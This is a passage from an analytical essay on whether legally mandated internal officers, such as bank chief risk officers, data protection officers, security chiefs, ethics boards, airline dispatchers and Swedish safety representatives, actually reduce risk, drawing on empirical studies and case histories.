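The other reason is moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, which Pernell and her co-authors apply to whole organisations. Once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, they suggest, the managers of its trading desks policed their own risks less. A manager who would once have refused a position that could lose $20 million now assumes that the chief risk officer will stop it if necessary.

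A manager may become less cautious after his bank appoints a chief risk officer simply because he regards risk as her department's job, even if the appointment doesn't make him feel virtuous. That is reasonable if her department can see his trades and limit them. If she has little control, it is dangerous, because she can't make up for the care he no longer takes. A law that creates a weak safety post could likewise lead engineers to stop checking their own work.

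Both explanations are plausible, but derivatives would also rise after the appointment if banks hired risk officers because they planned to trade more. A bank might well appoint the officer a year before it expands. Ellul and Yerramilli did find stronger risk functions at banks with larger derivatives businesses, and at banks whose chief executives gained more from a volatile share price.

Holding more derivatives also does not necessarily make a bank riskier. A bank that has lent at fixed rates can use a swap to protect itself against a rise in interest rates. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives did not have higher tail risk.

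Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before 2008 but avoided most of the trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether Canadian officers had different professional aims or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control. Either explanation would mean that creating the post does not by itself increase risk.

### Banks that had to create the post

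Dodd-Frank offers a better test of whether chief risk officers reduce risk, because some banks appointed one only when they had to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that when the Act passed in 2010, four of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold had no executive with "risk" in the title, and 14 of the 52 banks above $10 billion had no risk committee. They used difference-in-differences to test whether risk fell further at the banks that had to change than at those that already complied.

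After 2010, risk dropped sharply both at banks that had to add a chief risk officer or risk committee under the Dodd-Frank Act and at banks that already had one, and it dropped slightly more at the second group. The new posts therefore cannot explain the drop. Part of it probably came from the end of the financial crisis. Other parts of the Act may have contributed, such as stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit.

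The 2019 working paper even estimated that adding a chief risk officer increased volatility by 23% of the median. This is weak evidence that the four new officers made their banks riskier, because risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had the post. Risk at those banks therefore had further to fall afterwards, which could make the banks with new officers look riskier by comparison.

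A simple example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that volatility is 2 in normal years at both groups of banks, but that in 2008 and 2009 it reaches 5 at banks with an officer and 4 at banks without one. The averages for 2005 to 2010 are then 3 and about 2.67. After 2010 both groups return to 2, a fall of 1 at the banks that had an officer and about 0.67 at those that didn't. The method would therefore estimate that appointing an officer raised volatility by about 0.33, even though the two groups differed only in 2008 and 2009. When the researchers left out those two years, the study's estimated increase was no longer significant.

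They later extended the data to 2018 and used five measures of risk, including bad loans and the estimated chance of default. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* gives results for 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

That is roughly 4 results showing less risk, 17 showing more and 99 showing neither. If the posts had no effect and the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold, about 3 reductions and 3 increases would appear by chance. The 4 reductions are therefore no evidence of a benefit. The 17 increases are more than chance would predict, but all the specifications draw on the same few banks, so these results are far from independent.

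The team also used regression discontinuity to test the committee requirement. They compared banks with $3 billion to $10 billion in assets with banks of $10 billion to $17 billion and found no jump in risk at the $10 billion threshold. They could not test the officer requirement this way because almost no banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold (only three qualified in the working paper).

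Four banks are too few to rule out a useful effect. If a new officer cut risk by 5%, about the low end of Ellul and Yerramilli's range, this study would probably not detect it. The finding on committees is firmer because it comes from 14 banks and two methods. In both cases, though, the researchers could see mainly whether the officer's post or the committee existed. Public documents did not show them whether an officer had the right experience or actually reported to the committee.

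### Why the answers differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli counted chief credit officers and similar executives as risk officers if they covered the whole bank. By that definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, so the remaining differences between banks came from the officer's rank and pay and from the risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly tested whether having the post helps. A bank can obey the law and still score near the bottom of the index, which is the kind of symbolic compliance Edelman described.

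JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. Having a chief risk officer therefore does not guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. But this one case does not show that the officer was useless, since nobody knows how much the bank would have lost without her department.

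The studies also cover different years. Ellul and Yerramilli's data include the crisis, when their results tended to be stronger. The Dodd-Frank comparison depends on the years after 2010, when American banks had no comparable crisis. A risk officer who prevents rare disasters may have little visible effect in a calm decade.

The two studies also measure risk differently. A bank with a strong chief risk officer could buy more swaps and still suffer smaller losses on its worst days, if it uses the swaps for protection. Pernell's finding and Ellul and Yerramilli's could therefore both be right.

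*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, distinguishes banks that chose to form a risk committee from those that had to. It found no reduction in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to adopt one. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when the committee's members knew more about risk. The results varied by measure, as these banks had lower tail risk but higher volatility. In 2006, 24 of the 61 largest banks in the sample had a committee, and they did no better than the others over the next two years. This is in tension with Ellul and Yerramilli's results for the same period of the financial crisis.

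A committee may help only where the board wants it to. Another possibility is that banks set up a committee when they need one, and that forced committees achieved nothing because many of the banks required to have one had no problem for it to solve. Large banks with complicated businesses were more likely to have set one up before the law required it, and a simple lender may gain little from a committee because its ordinary accounts already show most of its risks.

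Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. The chairs described real monitoring, including regular conversations with the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, though people tend to judge the committees they run favorably. The law was meant to make directors think harder about risk, but regulatory tasks took up about half of the committees' meeting time, which may have left directors less time for that.

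#### Whose risk the officer is supposed to limit

Pernell's work suggests that a powerful risk officer can push a bank to take more risk, and the American rules do little to prevent this. Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, argues that a bank's shareholders want more risk than is good for the public, because they collect the gains while others share the losses. Government insurance may repay the depositors of a failed bank, for instance, and the failure can start runs on other banks. Even a risk officer who serves shareholders perfectly may therefore approve too much risk.

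Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to set standards that would protect individual banks and the financial system. Wishnick finds that the Fed's rules mostly prescribe procedure. A bank's risk committee must review policies, receive the chief risk officer's reports and keep records. The rules define the committee's purpose as keeping the bank sound only for the risk of running out of cash, and only at banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Ten of the 16 largest banks have committee charters that do not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. JPMorgan's charter does, so a bank can evidently include such a duty.

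Wishnick suggests that the Federal Reserve could require this language, tie committee members' pay to the bank's soundness, and take action against individual members who ignore breaches of risk limits. Nobody has tested these changes, and harsher penalties might make good directors harder to recruit. But the changes address a problem that giving the risk officer more authority would not solve. Strengthening an insider makes a firm more cautious only if she wants it to be, and a risk officer whose bonus depends on profits may not.

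### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. The bank's chief risk officer stepped down in April, and the bank did not fill the post until December. In March 2023, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed. Wishnick puts the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

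The vacancy was only part of the problem. On 31 May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022) sent the board a letter about how it managed risk. They found that the department responsible for checking risk "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature". Directors on the risk committee had not met the chief risk officer in private. (The letter was confidential, and the Federal Reserve released it only after the failure.)

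The letter also describes how the chief executive controlled what the directors knew about the officer. Both the risk and audit committees relied heavily on him to judge her performance. The law gave her two superiors so that she could appeal from one to the other, but here the directors mostly heard the chief executive's opinion of her. An officer in that position has good reason not to annoy the chief executive.

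At lower levels of the bank, committees run by the business lines made many of the decisions about risk, and the risk department had no clear way to challenge them. Executives' pay was not clearly linked to managing risk. The internal auditors, who might have reported all this to the board, had left the risk department out of their audit plans for both 2020 and 2021. The bank would still have received credit on Ellul and Yerramilli's index for having a chief risk officer.

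A strong officer might have helped, but she would have needed to act early. The bank had bought most of its long-term bonds before April 2022, while it still had a chief risk officer. By the time the post fell vacant, selling the bonds would have meant admitting large losses, and a new officer would have had to persuade the board to accept those losses at once to avoid a possible disaster later. The directors seem unlikely to have agreed. According to Wishnick, the risk committee tolerated breaches of the bank's own risk limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising rates.

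The supervisors had identified the weakness more than nine months before the run. In a letter, they told the board to produce a plan by 31 August 2022 that included private sessions with the chief risk officer. On that date, the bank had no chief risk officer. The supervisors did not use the letter to order the bank to reduce its holdings of long-term bonds in the meantime.

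## What have security and privacy officers done with legal backing?

American rules give a bank's chief risk officer two superiors but still let the bank dismiss her. European privacy law, by contrast, forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing her job. New York requires the security chief of a bank or insurer to sign an annual statement to the regulator. General American privacy enforcement does not require a privacy officer, but many large companies have appointed one.

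### Three kinds of legal backing

Since 2018, Article 37 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection officer at public authorities, and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. Under Article 39, the officer advises the company, checks whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator. Under Article 38, the company must consult her in good time on anything involving personal data, give her the resources she needs and let her report directly to top management. It may not tell her how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it.

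Suppose a supermarket wants to use loyalty card data to guess which customers are pregnant. Its data protection officer can tell the chief executive that this is unlawful, and she can consult the regulator. Her position is protected, and he cannot order her to change her opinion. But her advice does not bind the company, so he can still go ahead, and the regulation does not require anyone to tell the regulator that he rejected it.

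A company may also give another reason for dismissing a privacy officer, such as a reorganisation, and the real motive may be hard to prove. German law therefore requires just cause for removing an officer the company was legally required to appoint. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this rule in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), after a company removed an officer who also chaired its works council. The court allowed countries to give officers this extra protection, provided that a company can still remove one who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. An officer has such a conflict if her other duties include deciding why and how the company uses personal data, as a head of marketing's probably do.

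New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, relies more on signatures. Each company it fully covers must have a chief information security officer, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) added a requirement that the report include plans for fixing material weaknesses. The officer must also tell the board promptly about significant security incidents, according to Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements*.

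By 15 April each year, the company must file one of two statements. According to Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, it can either certify that it materially complied with the rule in the previous year, which requires supporting documents, or admit that it did not. If it admits this, it must list every section it missed and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that it has finished them. ComplianceForge, a seller of compliance documents, says the security officer and the highest-ranking executive must both sign the statement.

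The second statement gives a security officer an option that a finance chief does not have under Sarbanes-Oxley. Suppose a bank has not yet encrypted a database of 400,000 customers. The officer can offer to sign the admission, whereas refusing to sign anything could look disloyal. The chief executive then has to choose between encrypting the database and telling the regulator about it. But he could argue that one database is not "material", and the rule does not protect her from dismissal if she disagrees.

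The department has punished false certifications. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which held New York insurance licences, paid a $5 million fine, partly for wrongly certifying its compliance for three years. No published study seems to have measured whether the security officer's signature changes what companies spend or fix.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices privacy at most American companies under a statute that long predates the internet and prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. The statute doesn't require a privacy officer or specify whether, for example, keeping a customer's location for five years is unfair. Some industries, such as health care, also have their own privacy laws.

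### Did vague law make privacy officers stronger?

Bamberger and Mulligan, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that some privacy officers liked this vagueness. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. They then extended the project to Europe, and *Privacy in Europe* (2013) drew on more than 60 interviews from 2008 to 2012, most of them about two hours long. Nearly all the officers worked at large companies, and the researchers did not expect their answers to hold for companies in general.

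The American privacy officers said specific privacy statutes played a limited part in their work. Their superiors could not predict what the FTC or the public would object to next, so they deferred to the officers, whose job was to know. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to decide what that meant. Many of those interviewed belonged to senior management, and they spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as regulators and campaigners. One had 20 full-time staff and directed another 300 employees in the business units.

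A vague law can give a privacy officer more influence than a specific one. Suppose a photo app wants to sell its users' locations to advertisers. If the law lists ten requirements, the sale can go ahead once a lawyer has checked all ten, even if the privacy officer thinks customers would be horrified. If the law only requires that the sale not be unfair, the chief executive needs someone to estimate how the FTC would react. The privacy officer can then object to practices that legislators did not foresee.

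This works only if the chief executive fears the consequences the officer warns about. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to the FTC, which had become an active privacy enforcer, and to laws in 45 states that required companies to disclose data breaches, which newspapers then reported. A vague law that nobody enforced would give the officer little to warn about.

German law already required companies to have data protection officers, with independence, a reporting line to management and protection against discrimination. Many companies ignored it. One German officer guessed that more than half of companies lacked the required internal officer, and dismissed the likely fine with "who cares?" Some companies hired outside consultants because they were easier to get rid of.

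The German officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that their authority and budgets had grown recently, although the law on their position had not changed. They credited public scandals and new duties to disclose breaches. This suggests that the protected office alone was too weak, but it may still have mattered, because companies with an independent officer already had someone who could cite the scandals in internal arguments. One officer personally trained each board member for an hour.

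In France and Spain, by contrast, regulators had set detailed rules for registering databases and using data. Privacy officers there were generally lawyers, and they spent more effort meeting the formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that vaguer mandates encourage companies to develop their own expertise, while detailed ones encourage them to rely on the regulator's judgment.

Four countries are too few to establish this, and they differ in many ways besides the wording of their laws. German employees have seats on company boards, German works councils care about surveillance at work, and Germans remember how the Nazis used personal records. German law was also much more detailed than the FTC's standard. The interviews are some evidence that executives defer to an expert when they face an uncertain threat, but weaker evidence that legislators should write vague laws.

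American privacy officers may soon find out how much their influence depends on the FTC. The agency's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, spoke in Washington about its approach to privacy in September 2025, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (2025). He criticised his predecessors for treating the "unfair or deceptive" standard as a general privacy law, as Mondaq's *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy Rules and AI Regulation* reports, and wanted the agency to concentrate on specific statutes, such as the one protecting children. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, privacy officers at companies not covered by those statutes will now find it harder to win arguments, even if their titles and budgets stay the same.

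### What the engineers saw

Bamberger and Mulligan heard mainly from the people in charge of privacy. The law professor Ari Waldman wanted to know whether the policies those people set reached the engineers who build the products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms and nearly 80 technologists over 16 months. Of the interviews with technologists, the article uses only those with people who worked in high technology. Early interviewees recommended about a third of the participants, and Waldman found others through conferences and a professional network. Waldman did not claim that the participants represented all engineers.

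Many of the engineers thought privacy meant either encryption or telling users what the company does with their data. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. The engineers mostly settled privacy questions themselves, using what one called their "best intuition". The company's lawyers often waited for engineers to come to them.

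Google's privacy team was supposed to take part in design, but former employees said it approved products at the end and cared mainly about whether someone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying privacy had "checked the boxes", so the work could go ahead. Another former engineer said nobody at Google wanted to stop creativity, and suspected the privacy team did not want to either. The team could have objected, but apparently saw obstructing a launch as outside its role.

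Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, connected such findings to Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, arguing that training courses, audits and paper trails were replacing real privacy protection. Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), objected that it was wrong to conclude that privacy assessments were not working. Evidence from Waldman's engineers could not fully settle this dispute, because an assessment may have stopped a bad product before any engineer began work on it.

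Waldman's later book *Industry Unbound*, based on nearly four years of fieldwork, describes how managers weaken privacy staff without abolishing their jobs. They move money elsewhere, give the staff a superior who will not pass on their objections, or keep the privacy department away from product teams. Braithwaite had listed similar methods for drug companies. Waldman also found that many privacy staff sincerely believed in their work but gradually came to regard completed forms as real protection, a problem that job security does not solve.

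In both Edelman's theory and Bamberger and Mulligan's account, vague law gives power to a company's own experts, but the two differ on how the experts use it. An expert who fears the FTC may warn against selling location data, while one who mainly wants to please management may write a policy that allows it. The "vague law" argument therefore depends heavily on who employs the expert and what she expects to happen if she is wrong.

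### Can both accounts be right?

Both accounts can be true because the two groups of interviewees saw different parts of different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for excellence, and by Waldman's count their account is based on only nine leading privacy professionals. These officers could be telling the truth when they reported that the chief executive listened to them, and so could an engineer three levels down at another company who reported never having met a privacy specialist.

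Both kinds of testimony also have predictable errors. A privacy officer who has spent five years on a programme is likely to overestimate its influence. An engineer may underestimate it because she does not know, for example, that somebody removed location tracking from a product specification a month before she received it. Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and others at the same companies, so their account depends less on the officers. But the engineers they spoke to were often responsible for carrying out the privacy policies, so they would have heard of those policies anyway.

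The two accounts disagree about how common effective privacy officers are. Waldman's evidence covers more of the technology industry, and his interviews are more recent. Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner, in *Privacy Law in Practice*, likewise conclude from earlier interview studies that privacy staff are increasingly knowledgeable but that their own organisations limit what they can do. Officers with real influence over design were therefore probably a minority, at least in the 2010s. None of these studies directly measured an outcome, such as how much personal data similar apps collected at companies with strong and weak officers.

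Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their products. This matches the German officers' experience that scandals and enforcement made people listen. But Google signed settlements with the FTC in 2011 and 2012, and former employees still described its privacy team as one that ticked boxes. Enforcement may have to punish bad design specifically, because a company that expects the regulator to ask for documents can produce them without improving its design.

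### What regulators heard from Europe's protected officers

Waldman's engineers mostly worked under American law, which did not protect privacy officers. European regulators have since surveyed data protection officers, who do have legal protection, about their working conditions. Authorities in 25 countries or regions sent out questionnaires and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a report on the results in January 2024.

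Most of the officers who replied said they had the knowledge they needed, took no instructions on how to do the job, and had organisations that generally consulted them. But the regulators found that some organisations had not appointed an officer when they had to, and that many officers lacked time, money or staff. Some could not report to top management, and others had a second job that might conflict with this one, such as running the computer systems they were supposed to check.

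The replies probably make conditions look better than they are. An officer may hesitate to tell the regulator that her employer is breaking the law, especially if a manager reads her answers first, and organisations without an officer had less reason to reply. Consultation is also weak evidence of influence, because an officer can be consulted on every project and overruled each time.

A survey from the same month by noyb, an Austrian group that campaigns for stricter privacy enforcement, had less favorable results. Of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, about three quarters thought that an inspection of an average company would find relevant violations, though the group's supporters may have been more likely to answer. The two surveys are still compatible. European law seems to have stopped most employers from openly instructing their officers, but it has been less successful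 at making employers follow the officers' advice or give them enough staff.

A shortage of staff can defeat the protection without an obvious breach. Suppose a hospital group starts 60 projects a year that use patient data, and its officer needs five working days to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 300 days, but she has about 220, and the group asks her to spend half of those on other legal work, so she can review only 22 projects. The other 38 go ahead without a proper review, even though the chief executive has not instructed or penalised her. Article 38 requires the group to provide enough resources, but a regulator would have to inspect the hospital to notice the shortage.

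### The prosecution of Uber's security chief

A security officer may fear prosecution more than dismissal. In November 2016 two hackers told Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, that they had taken the company's data, which included information on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had given it sworn testimony about the company's security ten days before.

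Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

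Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, although he had known about the breach. Many security officers concluded that they would be blamed for decisions made above them. But the jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from investigators, not of failing to prevent one or of losing an argument with management, so an officer who tells the regulator the truth has little reason to expect the same treatment.

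Sullivan's conviction could therefore help a security officer whose chief executive wants to keep a breach quiet, because she can now reply that she might go to prison for helping him. She needs no special office to say this, and he may realise that he could be prosecuted too. The conviction would help her much less when she asks for $3 million to prevent a breach, because Sullivan's crime had nothing to do with the size of his budget.

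### The SolarWinds case

The SEC's case against SolarWinds worried security officers for a different reason. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its security chief, for fraud. It alleged that a statement on the company's website described strong password rules and access controls that SolarWinds did not have.

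Part of the evidence came from Brown's own warnings. In a 2018 presentation, he had written that the company's security left its critical assets in a "very vulnerable state". The SEC used the presentation to help argue that he knew the public statement was false. He had also signed internal certifications of the kind companies use to support the chief executive's signature on the accounts.

In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity amounted to poor accounting controls. He let the fraud claims over the website statement continue against the company and Brown. The SEC dropped the case before trial, on 20 November 2025, and cannot bring the same claims again. It said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

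The earlier calculation assumed that an objection on file would clear the head of security of blame, but the SolarWinds case made that assumption doubtful. With a 2% chance of serious harm and a possible personal loss of $5 million, keeping quiet cost her $50,000 on average, while objecting cost $40,000 once a law protected her from retaliation. Suppose she still has a 25% chance of taking the blame after a disaster, because her memo proves that she knew about the risk. This adds 0.02 × 0.25 × $5 million = $25,000 to the cost of objecting, bringing it to $65,000. Objecting is then more expensive than keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet.

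She could avoid much of this danger by also insisting that the company correct its public claims. An officer who writes that the passwords are weak and then approves a web page calling them strong is in a worse position than one who also objects to the page. The fraud claims that survived in 2024 concerned the public statement, so the decision gave security officers a good reason to check what their company tells customers. It gave them less reason to stop writing warnings, but a nervous officer or her lawyer might not make that distinction.

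### Stronger or more defensive?

Surveys show that security officers worry about liability, but they don't clearly show how this affects their decisions. The security company Proofpoint surveys about 1,600 security chiefs worldwide each year for its *Voice of the CISO*. In 2023, after Sullivan's conviction, 62% were concerned about their personal liability. In 2024, after the SEC had sued Brown in the SolarWinds case, 66% were. Most of the concern therefore predated that case, which may have added only a little.

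The same surveys asked whether the board agreed with the security chief on cybersecurity. The share saying yes rose from 62% in 2023 to 84% in 2024, then fell to 64% in 2025. An answer that changes by 20 points in a year is probably a poor guide to an officer's authority, and an officer may also agree with her board because she has stopped asking for things it would refuse. The rise would fit the idea that boards listened more carefully once their officers could face lawsuits, but the SEC's case was still pending during most of the period in which the figure fell.

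Better evidence would come from comparing officers' behavior before and after the two cases, such as how often they put objections in writing or reported incidents, but companies keep those records private. For now, it is plausible that prosecution made security officers more honest with regulators and more cautious about what they wrote to colleagues.

In Proofpoint's 2024 survey, 72% of officers said they would not join a company that did not insure them against claims of this kind. Insurance makes the job easier to fill, but it usually pays whether or not the officer warned anyone. In the last example, a policy that cut the officer's possible loss from $5 million to $1 million would lower the cost of silence to $10,000, but the cost of objecting only to $45,000. She would have even less reason to object, unless the policy paid more to officers who had reported the problem to the board.

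## What happens when the law lets an insider stop the work?

A European data protection officer can tell the chief executive that a project is unlawful, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. In some other fields, an insider can stop the work, and management cannot simply overrule her. Some laws require her approval before the work begins, so it cannot start if she says nothing, while others let the work continue until she interrupts it.

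### Research ethics boards

American universities and hospitals may not begin most federally funded studies on people until an ethics board, usually called an institutional review board, has approved them. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule require at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Most members can therefore be colleagues of the researchers they judge.

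University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. The board can also suspend a study if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A researcher can revise a rejected study and reapply, but the regulations provide no appeal to anyone above the board.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, as they report in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Ten sites used a faster procedure and 31 insisted on a full review. One site exempted the study from review and another rejected it as too risky, so at least one of those two misjudged the risk.

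Staff spent about 4,680 hours on these approvals, or more than 900 hours for each site that asked for a change to the study's procedures or substance. Only about five sites (12%) did so, and most of the other revisions concerned the wording of consent forms. Since 2020, federal rules have generally required a study at several American sites to use a single board, which should remove much of the repetition.

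The boards are fairly cheap to run. In *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers*, Sugarman, Getz and colleagues (2005) found a median operating cost of about $740,000 a year. The delays they cause probably do more harm than the expense. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,200 lives a year, and review postpones the trial that proves it by two months. About 200 people would then die whom the treatment could have saved. Whitney and Schneider argued in 2011 that regulators should count such deaths.

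The evidence that boards prevent harm is much thinner. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) identified 43 empirical studies of American boards, but those studies left open whether the boards protect participants. Boards do miss some dangers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that the board at Johns Hopkins had approved. In 2009 congressional investigators sent three commercial boards a proposal to pour a fictitious surgical gel into patients' abdomens. Two boards rejected it, but the third approved it.

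The best argument for the boards is historical. From 1932 to 1972, government researchers at Tuskegee in Alabama left black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. A board that read an honest description of that study today would almost certainly reject it, and researchers know this, so they do not propose such studies. If deterrence is the boards' main benefit, the number of studies they reject does not measure it.

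### Airline dispatchers

An airline dispatcher plans routes and fuel and watches the weather from the ground. Under American aviation rules, a large airline's scheduled flight may not leave until the dispatcher and the captain have both signed a release, which they may do only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If a storm closes in afterwards and either of them judges that the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the plan must change, although the captain has the final word in an emergency.

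Suppose a captain wants to leave Denver for Chicago with enough fuel for 30 minutes of circling, but the dispatcher expects delays of an hour. The dispatcher can refuse to sign until the airline loads more fuel, and her manager cannot send the flight without a dispatcher's signature. He could ask another certified dispatcher, since the rule allows any certified dispatcher to sign, but the captain would still have to agree too.

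The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses dispatchers individually, so a dispatcher who loses her job keeps her licence and can use it at another airline. As with the finance chiefs in Wu's study, being able to work elsewhere should make it easier to resist pressure. She could lose the licence, however, if she signed an unsafe release.

No public count of refused releases seems to exist. Large American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, but dispatchers deserve only part of the credit because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Most disagreements probably end when somebody adds fuel or changes the route, and safety researchers and passengers would never hear of them.

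### The qualified person at a medicine maker

In the European Union, a licensed medicine manufacturer must always have at least one "qualified person" available. Directive 2001/83 requires this person to have a university education in a relevant subject, such as pharmacy or chemistry, and practical experience in testing medicines. She must certify that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The company may not sell a batch without her certificate.

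This requires roughly what some of Braithwaite's drug companies did voluntarily, except that the company president cannot reverse the decision. Management could look for a more compliant qualified person, but if it replaces her unexpectedly, it must immediately inform the regulator. A sudden replacement during a dispute over a batch would be hard to explain.

Public records do not show how often qualified persons refuse to certify a batch. Their power to refuse does not help much, however, against a danger that nobody has thought to test for. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because they contained a probable carcinogen called NDMA. The impurity came from a manufacturing process that a Chinese supplier had adopted in 2012. Qualified persons had certified the affected medicines for years because the required tests did not include one for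 NDMA.

### Swedish safety representatives

Swedish law gives ordinary employees the power to stop work. Every workplace with five or more employees must have at least one safety representative, normally chosen by the local union. The representative can halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health, according to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, guidance from Arbetsmiljöverket, the national work environment authority. The representative can also stop people from working alone if safety requires it.

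If the employer agrees with the representative, they fix the problem, and work resumes once she is satisfied. If the employer disagrees, it must call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. The authority then either prohibits the work or lets it resume, and either side can appeal to a court. The paper workers' union, Pappers, has a form, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), on which the representative describes the danger, what might happen if work continued, and what management thought of her objection, so the inspector has something to check on arrival.

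Arbetsmiljöverket's *Årsredovisning 2025*, the authority's annual report, counts the stops that employers asked it to rule on.

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

Unions reported having about 96,000 safety representatives, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on why few people volunteer for the role. The 112 disputed stops in 2025 therefore amount to about one for every 860 representatives. Representatives in health and social care accounted for 36 of these stops, and those in education for 19. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with indoor conditions. The pandemic led to 30 of the disputes in 2021.

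The annual report does not give the share of stops that the authority upheld. Arbetsmiljöverket often gets the two sides to agree without issuing a ruling, so a published share would cover only the disputes that were hardest to settle. The table also leaves out every stop that the employer accepted, because nobody has to report those.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how often representatives misuse the power, for instance to pressure an employer during a pay dispute. There are about a hundred disputes over stops a year nationwide, which is some evidence against widespread abuse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because managers may accept doubtful stops to avoid an argument.

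#### What the representative risks

A Swedish safety representative does not have to pay damages for the losses her stop causes. According to the trade union confederation LO, the Labour Court ruled in 1979 that her colleagues keep full pay during a stop if she had good grounds for it. Eurofound's *Substantial damages paid to dismissed safety steward* (1997) adds that the court did not want to set the standard so high that representatives would be afraid to act. If the stop was unjustified, colleagues may lose wages. That probably discourages frivolous stops better than a fine would, because she has to work next to them afterwards.

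The protection against dismissal is less reliable. In 1997 a water leak interrupted production at Ericsson Components. A supervisor wanted to restart the machines, but the safety representative refused because nobody knew how much electrical equipment the water had damaged. He told his colleagues they did not have to work if they were afraid. The company dismissed him without notice. His union sued, and the company settled quickly for what Eurofound describes as a large sum, but he had to leave his job.

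The usual compensation for someone with his two years of service was 16 months' wages, and he probably got more. A company willing to pay that much can still remove a representative it dislikes. Participants in union focus groups told Arbetsmiljöverket that fear of conflict with the boss discourages people from taking the role, and that people on insecure contracts worry they could lose their jobs if they are seen as troublemakers. The power to stop work may therefore be weakest in the workplaces with the most temporary staff.

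### How much a wrongful stop costs

The Swedish system limits the cost of a mistaken stop by settling disputes quickly. Suppose a stop idles 20 people at a cost of $10,000 a day, and one stop in 50 prevents a serious injury. If each stop lasts a day, preventing the injury costs 50 × $10,000 = $500,000. If the authority took 30 days to send an inspector, preventing the same injury would cost $15 million, even though the representative's judgement was just as good.

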